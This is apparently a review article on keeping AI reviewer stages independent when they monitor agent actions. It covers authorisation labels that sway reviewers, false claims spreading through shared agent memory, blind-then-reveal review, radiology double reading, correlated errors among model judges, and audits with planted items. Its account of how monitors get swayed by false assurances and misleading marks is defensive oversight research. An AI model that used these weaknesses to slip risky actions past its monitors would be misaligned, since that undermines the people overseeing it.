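The same label made reviewers refuse legitimate requests. Hu included 16 routine actions, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors. With the label intact, the three reviewers refused 47%, 57% and 100% of these, and after the chain they refused none.

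On average, the reviewers approved 3% of risky actions and 32% of routine ones with the label, compared with 68% and 100% after the chain. The gap was about 30 percentage points in both cases, so the label made reviewers more cautious about everything but no better at telling risky actions from routine ones. A company that considers a wrongful approval much worse than a wrongful refusal should still want to keep the label.

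Instructions had different effects on different models. When Hu told reviewers to accept only verified authorisation, the missing label no longer affected Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. But the same instruction made Qwen2.5-1.5B more sensitive to the missing label, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many routine requests even with "verified" in the note.

A better summariser preserved the wording in 98% of notes instead of 59%, but reviewers still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions, only about 10 points fewer than before. These summaries often stated that the action was authorised and mentioned the lack of verification only at the end, where it was no longer clear that it referred to the authorisation.

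Putting the status in a separate data field helped only with some summarisers. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in over 85% of its summaries, but preserved a status written as an ordinary sentence in at most 25%. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the sentence every time and the field in only 10% of its summaries. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim in a form that the reviewer reads directly, but did not build such a system. Most of the reviewers were also small open models, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

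### False claims in shared memory

Some teams of agents keep a shared memory, where one agent stores a claim and others read it later. If an agent reads a claim, rewords it and stores it again, the new version looks like a second source. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents for six rounds on fictional scenarios. A separate agent then answered questions using only the shared memory.

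When the memory contained a false claim and nothing to contradict it, this agent repeated the claim in 97 to 99% of tests. The result was similar for all four models, including Claude Opus 5, so a stronger model can't make up for a memory that holds only the error. Because the agent had no other source, the tests don't show how readily it would believe a false claim that it could check.

Li and colleagues also compared rules for deciding which claims to store.

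| Rule | False claims stored | True claims stored |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% |
| Require two apparently independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Require support from an authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

Requiring two sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. Removing duplicates did little to stop errors. Mem0, a memory system that merges repeated claims, absorbed 67% of what agents running on Gemma-3-12B tried to store, but the reader gave the false answer in 32% of tests whether or not Mem0 was used.

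Requiring an authoritative source worked best, cutting the share of false answers to 6–9%, from 32–47% when the team stored everything. But this rule relies on each source's declared type, so a reworded falsehood labelled as authoritative can still get through.

False claims spread less when agents have other material to work with. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a false fact and measured the share of the other agents' later responses that endorsed or relied on it. This share ranged from 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

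The same study tracked how far marked pieces of information travelled through a team. How the agents were connected explained 7 to 40% of the variation. An agent that merged several reports was more likely to drop something only one of them contained than an agent passing work along a straight chain. In one example, one agent tells a deployment agent which software image is verified, and another tells it to use a different image. The deployment agent writes a complete, valid configuration that leaves out the verified image, and a reviewer who checks only whether the configuration works would pass it.

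## Judging first and seeing earlier marks afterwards

Hiding earlier marks from a reviewer discards any correct information they contain. One compromise is to have the reviewer judge the item blind, then show it the marks and let it change its verdict. This protects most verdicts that were initially right. It helps much less when the first verdict was wrong and the reviewer can't check the mark, and it can make a reviewer stick to a wrong first answer.

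### The procedure step by step

Suppose the invented company uses this procedure on the branch deletion, which the fast model has flagged. The stronger model reaches a verdict from only the user's request and the command. The flag can't influence where it looks or what it concludes, and on other actions the absence of a flag can't lead it to stop looking. This step fails if a mark gets through some other way, such as a comment in the code. It can also fail if the reviewer searches less thoroughly because marks will come later. Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected CAD marks later looked at less of the image in their first search than readers who had no CAD.

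The system then stores the verdict, the reasons and a confidence level where the model can't alter them. Without this record, a reviewer who has seen the flag may reinterpret its earlier evidence to fit the flag. The stored verdict also lets the company measure how much the reviewer defers to the flag, and an aggregator combine the flag with an independent judgment without counting the flag twice. A verdict stored without reasons is less useful because it gives the reviewer no evidence to weigh against the flag.

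Next, the system reveals the flag and any note that came with it. The reviewer may then notice something it overlooked. It may also accept a wrong flag, or stick to a wrong first answer when the flag is correct.

Finally, the reviewer keeps or changes its verdict and records why. A reason to change should cite evidence, such as "according to the note, these branches are on a shared server, and the command confirms it", and not just repeat the mark, as "the fast model flagged it" does. Requiring a reason makes silent conformity easier to spot, though a reviewer can make one up afterwards. Like any blind review, the procedure also doesn't stop reviewers from making the same mistakes on cases they all find hard.

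Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues developed further in 2015. An examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and documents its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner may "find" features in a smudged print because the suspect's print has them. The procedure also limits and records later changes to the first analysis. A 2006 experiment by Dror and colleagues shows why such a rule might be needed, although it didn't test the rule. Five fingerprint examiners each looked again at a pair of prints that they had matched years earlier. The researchers told them that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification, and four of the five no longer declared a match.

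### Delaying the marks in search tasks

Kunar's two experiments, each with 20 untrained students, used much the same task as the later ones by Kunar and Watson. A tenth of the images contained an inserted cancer. A red box marked the cancer correctly in 60% of these images and appeared in the wrong place in another 20%. The remaining 20% had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

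In one experiment, boxes marking suspected cancers either appeared with the image or were available on request after participants had answered. Participants missed more cancers when they had to request the boxes (32% versus 26%) but raised false alarms on fewer healthy images (17% versus 30%). They requested the boxes in only 34% of trials, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of not seeing them. When a healthy image had a false box, participants raised more false alarms after requesting it than when it appeared automatically.

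The other experiment is a better test of delay, because its delayed boxes always appeared after participants' first answer. Participants missed 21% of cancers with delayed boxes and 29% with immediate ones, and false alarms did not differ significantly. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the boxes were delayed (11%, compared with 6%). Kunar suggests that some participants defended their first answer when the box contradicted it.

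The whole gain came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. Some participants may have found the cancer before the box could distract them, which is how the procedure should work. But participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who had missed the cancer could have trusted the misplaced box, changed the answer to "present" and scored a hit. Kunar thinks this second explanation is more likely, partly because participants spent only about half a second on the second look. Delaying the boxes made no significant difference for cancers with no box at all, so the experiment gives little reason to expect delay to help with unmarked findings.

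Another design did prevent the software's misses from affecting people. Drew and colleagues had 31 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, as AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports. The software showed its assessment of a region only after a student had selected it. Students did no worse on targets the software missed, and when targets were rare, they did slightly better overall than without software. However, this design can't alert readers to anything they overlooked.

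*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar idea outside medicine. Participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company imposes such a step on human reviewers, some will probably look for ways around it.

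### Blind second readers in breast screening

In England, two people read each screening mammogram, and arbiters settle disagreements. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others don't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices in records of 1.1 million women.

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time in both cases. Seeing a decision to recall therefore seems to have swayed second readers, whereas seeing a decision not to recall did not. Agreement between the two readers usually settles the case, so a recall that the second reader merely follows may never reach the arbiters.

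In Cooper and colleagues' figures, screening at blind readings found 289 cancers that the first reader had passed, or 8.6% of all the cancers it detected there. At exposed readings it found 584, or 9.3%. These figures give no sign that seeing an all-clear made second readers less likely to catch what the first had missed. This differs from the evidence on CAD, perhaps because first readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers expect an all-clear.

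Centres that hid the first reader's decisions from the second reader also recalled fewer women overall, and 22.1% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. But first readers at those centres recalled fewer women too. Hiding decisions from the second reader can't have caused that, so some of the difference must come from the centres themselves.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme without arbitration, where blind double reading caught 83% of cancers and exposed double reading caught 76%. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Without an arbiter, nobody corrects the result if the second reader gives way to the first, so independence may matter more there.

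In Scotland, the second reader of a mammogram starts blind but may look at the first reader's opinion. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with less experienced ones. If no second reader had looked at the first opinion, it should make little difference which of the two read first. The records don't show who looked or when, so we can't tell whether second readers formed a view before looking. A system that invites people to judge first but doesn't require it leaves the same uncertainty.

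### An alarm that appears after the verdict

In PRAIM, a German study of mammography screening, radiologists read each image before the software raised any alarm. If a radiologist called an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist read their images with this software.

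The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, more than twice the rate for recalls in general, so the radiologists who changed their minds often had good reason. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

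The same software also tagged about 59% of these women's images as "normal", but radiologists could see these tags before they read the images. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged images, or 0.13 per 1,000. They found 25 among 107,164 images that the software also rated normal but that both radiologists read in other viewers, which didn't show the tags, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tags may have led radiologists to dismiss some cancers. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose tags they could see, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

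Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. Unlike MASAI, the study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred it for images already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the result combines the effects of the tags and the alerts, so it can't show how much the timing of the alerts contributed.

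### A wrong answer before and after the model's own

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of order directly by asking Claude Opus 5 to answer 53 factual questions. Liu showed the model a plausible wrong answer, presented as another agent's conclusion, either before it started or after it had committed to its own answer. In some trials the model could search the web, open pages and run code. In others it could only search, and the prompt limited it to three searches.

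| Claim from the other agent | Correct, search only | Gave the wrong claim, search only | Correct, all tools | Gave the wrong claim, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 0% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Wrong, shown first | 34.0% | 54.2% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| Wrong, shown after the model's own answer | 37.8% | 31.6% | 98.1% | 1.4% |
| Correct, shown first | 99.5% | n/a | not tested | n/a |

With only search, the model never gave the wrong claim without being shown it. It adopted the claim 31.6% of the time when it saw it after answering, and 54.2% of the time when it saw it first. Labelling the claim as unverified and telling the model to treat it as a hypothesis only lowered the 54.2% to 49.5%. With all its tools, the model mostly resisted the claim in either order. A company that can give its reviewer the tools to check claims would gain more from that than from changing the order of the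 steps.

Under the search-only limit, 65 of the model's 68 correct stored answers stayed correct after it saw the other agent's claim. Of its 141 wrong answers, 64 changed to the other agent's wrong claim and 14 became correct. Judging first protected the model when it had already found the correct answer, but the other agent could still persuade it when it had not.

The wrong claim did not lower accuracy, because it mostly replaced other wrong answers, but it did raise the model's confidence. With search only, average confidence was 46 out of 100 with no claim, 69 with the wrong claim first and 63 with it afterwards. This is dangerous in a pipeline that sends disagreements to a person, because two wrong answers that would have differed now match. The company can still use the stored blind verdict to see that the reviewers disagreed before the reveal, and call in a person on that basis.

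Blind review gives up the benefit of seeing a correct claim, which raised accuracy from 32.5% to 99.5% (last row of the table). Liu did not test showing a correct claim after the model had given its own answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of this benefit remains when the model answers first.

Liu preregistered the analysis, but under the registered rules the results count only as exploratory because the model exceeded its tool budget in 15.5% of trials. The prompts for the two orders also differed in length and wording, which could explain part of the gap. Liu chose questions that the model could not answer from memory and that a quick search would not settle. Without the 27 questions that the model never answered correctly by search alone, the effect of order shrinks from 23 points to 12. Ordinary review tasks may show an even smaller effect.

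### Writing down claims before criticism arrives

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the procedure. Before reading a user's reply, an agent lists the main claims behind its work, the evidence for each claim and its confidence in each, from 0 to 1. It then reconsiders only the claims the reply concerns, and changes the work only where its confidence has fallen below 0.5. If the reply is vague and every claim is strong, the agent asks the user what is wrong.

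Bui tested this with five Gemini models on 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were sound and received mistaken criticism, and the other five were flawed and received a valid correction.

| Checklist | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed | All work passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Written after the criticism | 45.3% | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Written before, without confidence numbers | 42.7% | 23 of 25 | 66% |
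| Written before, with confidence numbers | 12.0% | 23 of 25 | 89% |

The same checklist recovered less than a quarter of the gain in passing work when the agent wrote it after reading the criticism. This makes sense under the 0.5 rule, because an agent that has just read a complaint can lower its confidence and then follow the rule to the wrong conclusion. But an early checklist did little better than a late one when it had no confidence numbers and the agent was told to change whatever the reply contradicted. The agent needs both an early record and a rule that gives that record weight in the final decision.

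An instruction may be able to replace the record on tasks like these. In separate runs on the same 20 pieces, Bui told the models to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence. With this instruction, the models spoiled sound work in 4 of 75 cases, compared with 35 of 75 without it. However, standing firm was usually right in this test, because three quarters of the criticism was wrong.

The early checklist hurt performance when more of the criticism was right. In a two-turn finance test, over 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. The four weaker models passed 66 to 74% of the tasks without a checklist but 20 to 52% with one, because they defended calculations that had been guesses. The strongest model, whose first calculations were better, passed 86% without a checklist and 84% with one.

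Both effects appeared in a code review experiment in which four models each submitted a patch and a reviewer then complained about one requirement. A hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid. With the checklist, every model broke fewer requirements in response to mistaken complaints, but the share of valid complaints that led to no edit rose from 26% to 44%. Three of the four models still finished more tasks, so the checklist was usually worth using here. In the code-auditing test described earlier, having DeepSeek-Chat give a first verdict before seeing the notes also helped only modestly against false assurances.

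A stored record can also pick up the influence it should exclude. In one of Bui's coding sessions, an agent had met all six of its goals and rightly ignored a vague complaint. Its next checklist recorded that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When another complaint arrived, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals. A company that updates its records between rounds therefore needs to keep the original verdict separate and label complaints as such.

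Bui's agents were defending their own work, whereas a reviewer in a pipeline usually judges someone else's. An author may have more relevant evidence, such as test results, and may also be more inclined to defend the work, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to reviewers. The finance result is still a good reason to store what the reviewer checked, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether the reviewer verified a claim or made a confident guess.

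### What the extra pass costs

When real problems are rare, a blind second reviewer must check many cases to find each additional one. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a blind second reader examined 99,013 mammograms and added 82 cancers to the 616 that single reading had found. That is about 1,200 readings for each extra cancer, and the second reader also recalled another 612 women. Disagreements between readers take additional time. De Vries and colleagues estimate that a pair of readers with low agreement (0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect) sends 36 more cases per 1,000 to an arbiter than a pair with high agreement (0.8).

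Revealing earlier marks after a first judgment also takes time. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 99 seconds on images that triggered the alert, compared with 30 seconds on images with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag. Bui's checklists added about 17,500 tokens to a coding session when the agent wrote one before every reply. Writing one only when the agent was unsure cut this by 85%. Committing to a verdict makes little sense before the work is finished. In those sessions, which mixed valid and mistaken complaints about unfinished code, agents completed 44% of tasks with no checklist, 28% with one every time and 36% with one only when unsure.

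A company can save money by revealing earlier marks only when they differ from the blind verdict, as PRAIM did with its alerts. Suppose the fast model and the stronger model each catch 80% of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly flag 10% of the 9,900 sound ones, with independent errors. Their verdicts then differ on 32 harmful actions and 1,782 sound ones, so the stronger model has to review about 18% of the 10,000 actions a second time.

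The value of the second look depends on how the company acts on the verdicts. If either model's objection is enough to stop an action, the trade-off is the same as in exposed review. The second look can free some of the 1,782 sound actions, but it can't stop any more harmful ones and may release some. If the stronger model alone decides, the second look can also help it catch the 16 harmful actions that it allowed and the fast model flagged.

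## Designing stages that stay independent

Hiding earlier marks from a reviewer solves only part of the problem, because two models that never see each other's work can still make the same mistakes. The invented company needs both rules for what each stage sees and a second reviewer whose errors differ from the first one's. As before, 100 of its 10,000 daily actions are harmful. The fast model and the stronger model each catch 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 10% of the rest.

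### What each stage may see

| Stage | When it runs | Item and requirements | Raw evidence | Earlier marks | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | On every action | Yes | Whatever fits in a quick check | None | Who wrote each record |
| Stronger model | On every action | Yes | Yes, with tools to look things up | None | Who wrote each record |
| Claim checker | When the two models disagree | No | Only the passage that a claim cites | One claim at a time | Where the passage came from |
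| Arbiter | After the claim checker | Yes | Yes | Checked claims from both models, without verdicts or scores | Who made each claim, and whether it passed the check |
| Human | When the arbiter is unsure | Yes | Yes | All of them, after recording a first view | Everything |
| Auditor | On a sample of all actions | Yes | Yes | None until the audit verdict is stored | Who wrote each record |

*ATOBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that probe software for weaknesses, sets similar limits for its own AI judges. Two judges review each record separately, without knowing which model produced it. A verifier then sees one claim from a review and the excerpts it cites, but gives no score. An adjudicator reviews the case only if the judges disagree or the cited evidence is faulty. Checking every review this way also catches judges who agree for a bad reason, but takes more work than checking only disagreements.

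"None" in the table also covers the less obvious marks described earlier, such as old scores, code comments and the agent's own account of why a command is safe.

The company should show reviewers the user's request, because nobody can judge the branch deletion without it. Song tested three outside models as reviewers with and without the request. Withholding it seemed to help the two weaker models slightly and made no difference to the strongest, but Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

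It is less clear how much of the agent's history to show a reviewer. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate critic model examined the work of seven coding agents and sent its findings back for repair. Showing the critic the agent's full history improved results on one set of coding tasks, but not consistently on another. The researchers also compared critics guided only by the task's requirements with critics guided by both the requirements and the agent's claims. Critics guided only by the requirements did better by 1 to 1.5 percentage points in three of four comparisons, and worse by 2.2 points in the fourth. These differences are too small and inconsistent to justify a firm rule.

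### Three uses of a flag

The company can use a flag to decide which actions get more review, use it to show a reviewer where to look, or count it as a vote on the verdict. Each use needs a different amount of blinding.

The scheduling software can read the flag and give the branch deletion a longer review without showing the flag to the reviewer. However, a reviewer who only ever receives flagged actions may still infer that each one is suspicious. Mixing in unflagged actions prevents this.

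A first stage can also use its own confidence to choose which items to pass on. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe an AI system built at Google DeepMind that checks whether sentences are factually accurate. People reviewed only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the system's confidence was 62% or lower. They judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result.

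Selecting by confidence has worked less well on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as agents' plans that might be unsafe. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. Selecting by confidence also can't catch errors that the first stage makes confidently, so some items need review however confident the first stage is.

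A flag that points to a specific place is useless unless the reviewer sees it, so the reviewer cannot stay blind to it throughout. The judge-then-reveal procedure described earlier is the natural way to reveal it. The company should pass on the location and the factual claim ("this command names the shared server") but not the verdict.

Votes need the strictest blinding, because otherwise the company may count the same flag twice. It should count only votes stored before the reviewer sees earlier flags or verdicts.

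### Why blind reviewers still share errors

Song tested whether a second review helps more when it comes from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each one. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed these 30 pieces in 900 sessions under ten conditions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

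One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 22 points. But on the 29 items where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model.

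A fresh session alone gave no significant gain. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written it. (The score, called F1, combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.)

Even the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, together they would have found about 96, but they found 85. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro brought the total to only 87.

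The size of the mixed pair's advantage over Claude alone is uncertain. The main comparison used the first run of each condition. Claude found 56 errors in that run but only 37 and 29 in its other two. Also, most of Claude's first-run reviews were in English, but the matching program compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

The best second reviewer may depend on the material. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but lower on the tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

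Larger studies confirm that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When models judged weaker models, they scored them too highly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

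Buying the best model from each of several companies is therefore a poor way to get independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

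A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about 1.4 effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never provide more than 2.6 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for the same model added less than a new family did.

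Kohli's panel was no better than its best single member, and its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Items that people also found ambiguous explained little of the shortfall, which suggests that models share blind spots that people don't have. However, the answers counted as correct were majority opinions among 100 people about how two sentences relate, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings.

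Judges of different strength share fewer errors, but that doesn't always make a better panel. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Because a reviewer can be very different from the first one and still be inaccurate, the company should choose the pair that together miss the fewest harmful actions in its own tests.

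People's errors may overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors by groups of three people and by a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. Choosing whichever was right on each item would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods the researchers tried came close to that.

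### Combining the verdicts

The company should count each source of evidence once, however many reviewers cite it. A source can be a reviewer, a tool or a record. In *When Tools Silently Lie* by Tao and Yin (2026), a data tool sometimes returned false values without warning. In one test, a model that restarted a task was right in all 48 attempts when the tool then returned correct values, and in none of 48 when the tool returned false values again. Two reviewers who query the same faulty tool both base their verdicts on the same evidence.

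People often overlook this kind of overlap. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists failed to allow for the correlation between their own information and an AI's predictions, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "correlation neglect" and develops a theory of when it makes AI advice harmful.

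With only two reviewers, the company doesn't need to assume that their errors are independent. It can record how often audited actions prove harmful when both models flagged them, when only one did, and when neither did, and use those rates directly. If errors were independent, about 4 of the roughly 8,000 actions that both models clear would be harmful. If the same 20 actions are hard for both models, as in the earlier example of shared difficulty, 13 would be harmful. An aggregator that multiplies the two models' odds as if they were independent would understate the risk by a factor of three. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the errors that judges share.

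When the models disagree, the company has to decide which verdict to follow. In the example, they disagree on about 1,800 actions a day, which would take one person 30 hours to review at a minute each. A third model should therefore act as arbiter and pass only the cases it can't settle to a person. The table assumes that the arbiter is as accurate as the other two models and that the models' false alarms are independent.

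| Rule | Harmful actions stopped if errors are independent | Harmful actions stopped if the same 20 are hard for all | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model decides alone | 80 | 80 | 990 |
| Both models must object | 64 | 73 | 99 |
| Either model can object | 96 | 87 | 1,881 |
| Arbiter settles disagreements | 90 | About 82 | 277 |

The arbiter's main benefit is fewer wrongful blocks. If the same actions are hard for all three models, using them together stops hardly any more harmful actions than using the stronger model alone. Compared with the arbiter, letting either model block an action stops about six more harmful actions but also blocks about 1,600 more sound ones, or roughly 250 to 300 wrongful blocks for each extra harmful action stopped. A company should use the arbiter if it considers one miss as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, and let either model block an action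 if it considers one miss as bad as 500.

Larger panels can save money by checking only close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that replacing one judge's vote can change a majority only when the margin is a single vote. When seven judges reviewed computer code, a further check on 16.2% of the items raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The check used some of the same tests that defined the right answer, so it never rejected correct code, and a real arbiter would do worse. This method also doesn't correct unanimous errors.

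### Passing on evidence without the conclusion

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of AI assistance lead human fact-checkers to trust the AI too much. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, separate groups saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual fact-checkers were right.

| What fact-checkers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
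|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing evidence alone was the only form of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and AI over all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. An overall verdict shown with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. The opposing outputs neither helped nor did harm, so giving an arbiter two conflicting opinions as well as the evidence may add little.

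In a later round, when the fact-checkers had more practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Quoted evidence can also mislead by omission, because a reader who sees only the selected quotations may overlook the rest, as radiologists overlook unmarked cancers.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people Sonnet's three best answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. On items where Sonnet's answer was wrong, groups were right 20.6% of the time with the suggestions and 36.7% without them. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans (81.2% with the suggestions, 89.7% without). The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference.

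In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer called Sauron that shares evidence but gives separate verdicts. It checks an agent's work against a list of criteria, such as "the saved total matches the account data". An investigator model searches the agent's log and the files it changed, then proposes factual claims and cites a source for each. Software compares exact values with the source. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage. Another step accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it, and each verdict comes with a list of those claims.

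On 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for the best rival, and cost 23% less. On a smaller test set, removing access to the log lowered the score by 0.15. Removing claim checking lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Investigating each criterion in its own session didn't improve the score and raised the cost by 63%.

Sharing evidence between verdicts therefore did no visible harm here. But in the shared sessions, one investigator gathers the evidence and proposes the verdicts for a group of related criteria, so the verdicts aren't independent, even though they are separate. If the investigator overlooks a record, its verdicts on all the criteria that depend on that record will be less reliable. The company's two reviewers should each gather their own evidence and pool it only for the arbiter.

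Weaker evidence suggests that passing on conclusions harms AI reviewers too. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports a pilot in which a verifier saw the first model's 15 findings and confirmed them all, and a third model then accepted them all. The pilot covered only three pieces of work, and Song no longer relies on its conclusions. Tao and Yin compared second attempts that did not see the first answer with second attempts that received it as an untrusted claim to check. On 118 tasks where the tool had returned a false value once, attempts without the first answer always succeeded, while attempts with it succeeded 90% of the time. But when people scored 20 of the tasks, both kinds of attempt succeeded on all of them, so automatic scoring may explain much of the gap.

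### A routine audit

The company can't tell from its ordinary records whether its reviewers are still independent, so it needs a regular audit. Part of the audit is a blind review of a random sample that includes actions no model flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows an efficient way to choose the sample. A second AI judge re-examined 300 of the medical claims that an AI verifier had accepted, and rejected 11. A clinical expert then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The researchers weighted the expert's results by how many claims the judge had rejected and accepted, to estimate how many wrong claims the verifier had accepted.

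Random samples take a long time to reveal rare misses. Suppose a person audits 100 of the roughly 8,000 actions that both models clear each day. One day's sample will usually contain no harmful actions. After 90 days, the audit should have found four or five if the models' errors are independent, and about 15 if their errors are concentrated in the same 20 hard actions.

The company therefore also needs planted items whose correct verdicts it already knows. It can take past actions with settled outcomes, attach a false assurance to harmful ones and a false alarm to sound ones, and replay them without executing anything. Sanayei and colleagues provide a useful example with 637 pairs of agent runs, each pairing a run that contains a planted fault with a clean version of the same run. The clean versions expose a reviewer that flags everything. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged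 2% of the clean versions.

The audit should run each planted item twice blind, once with a false mark and once with a true mark. The net shift is the number of induced errors minus the number of verdicts that changed from wrong to right with the false mark.

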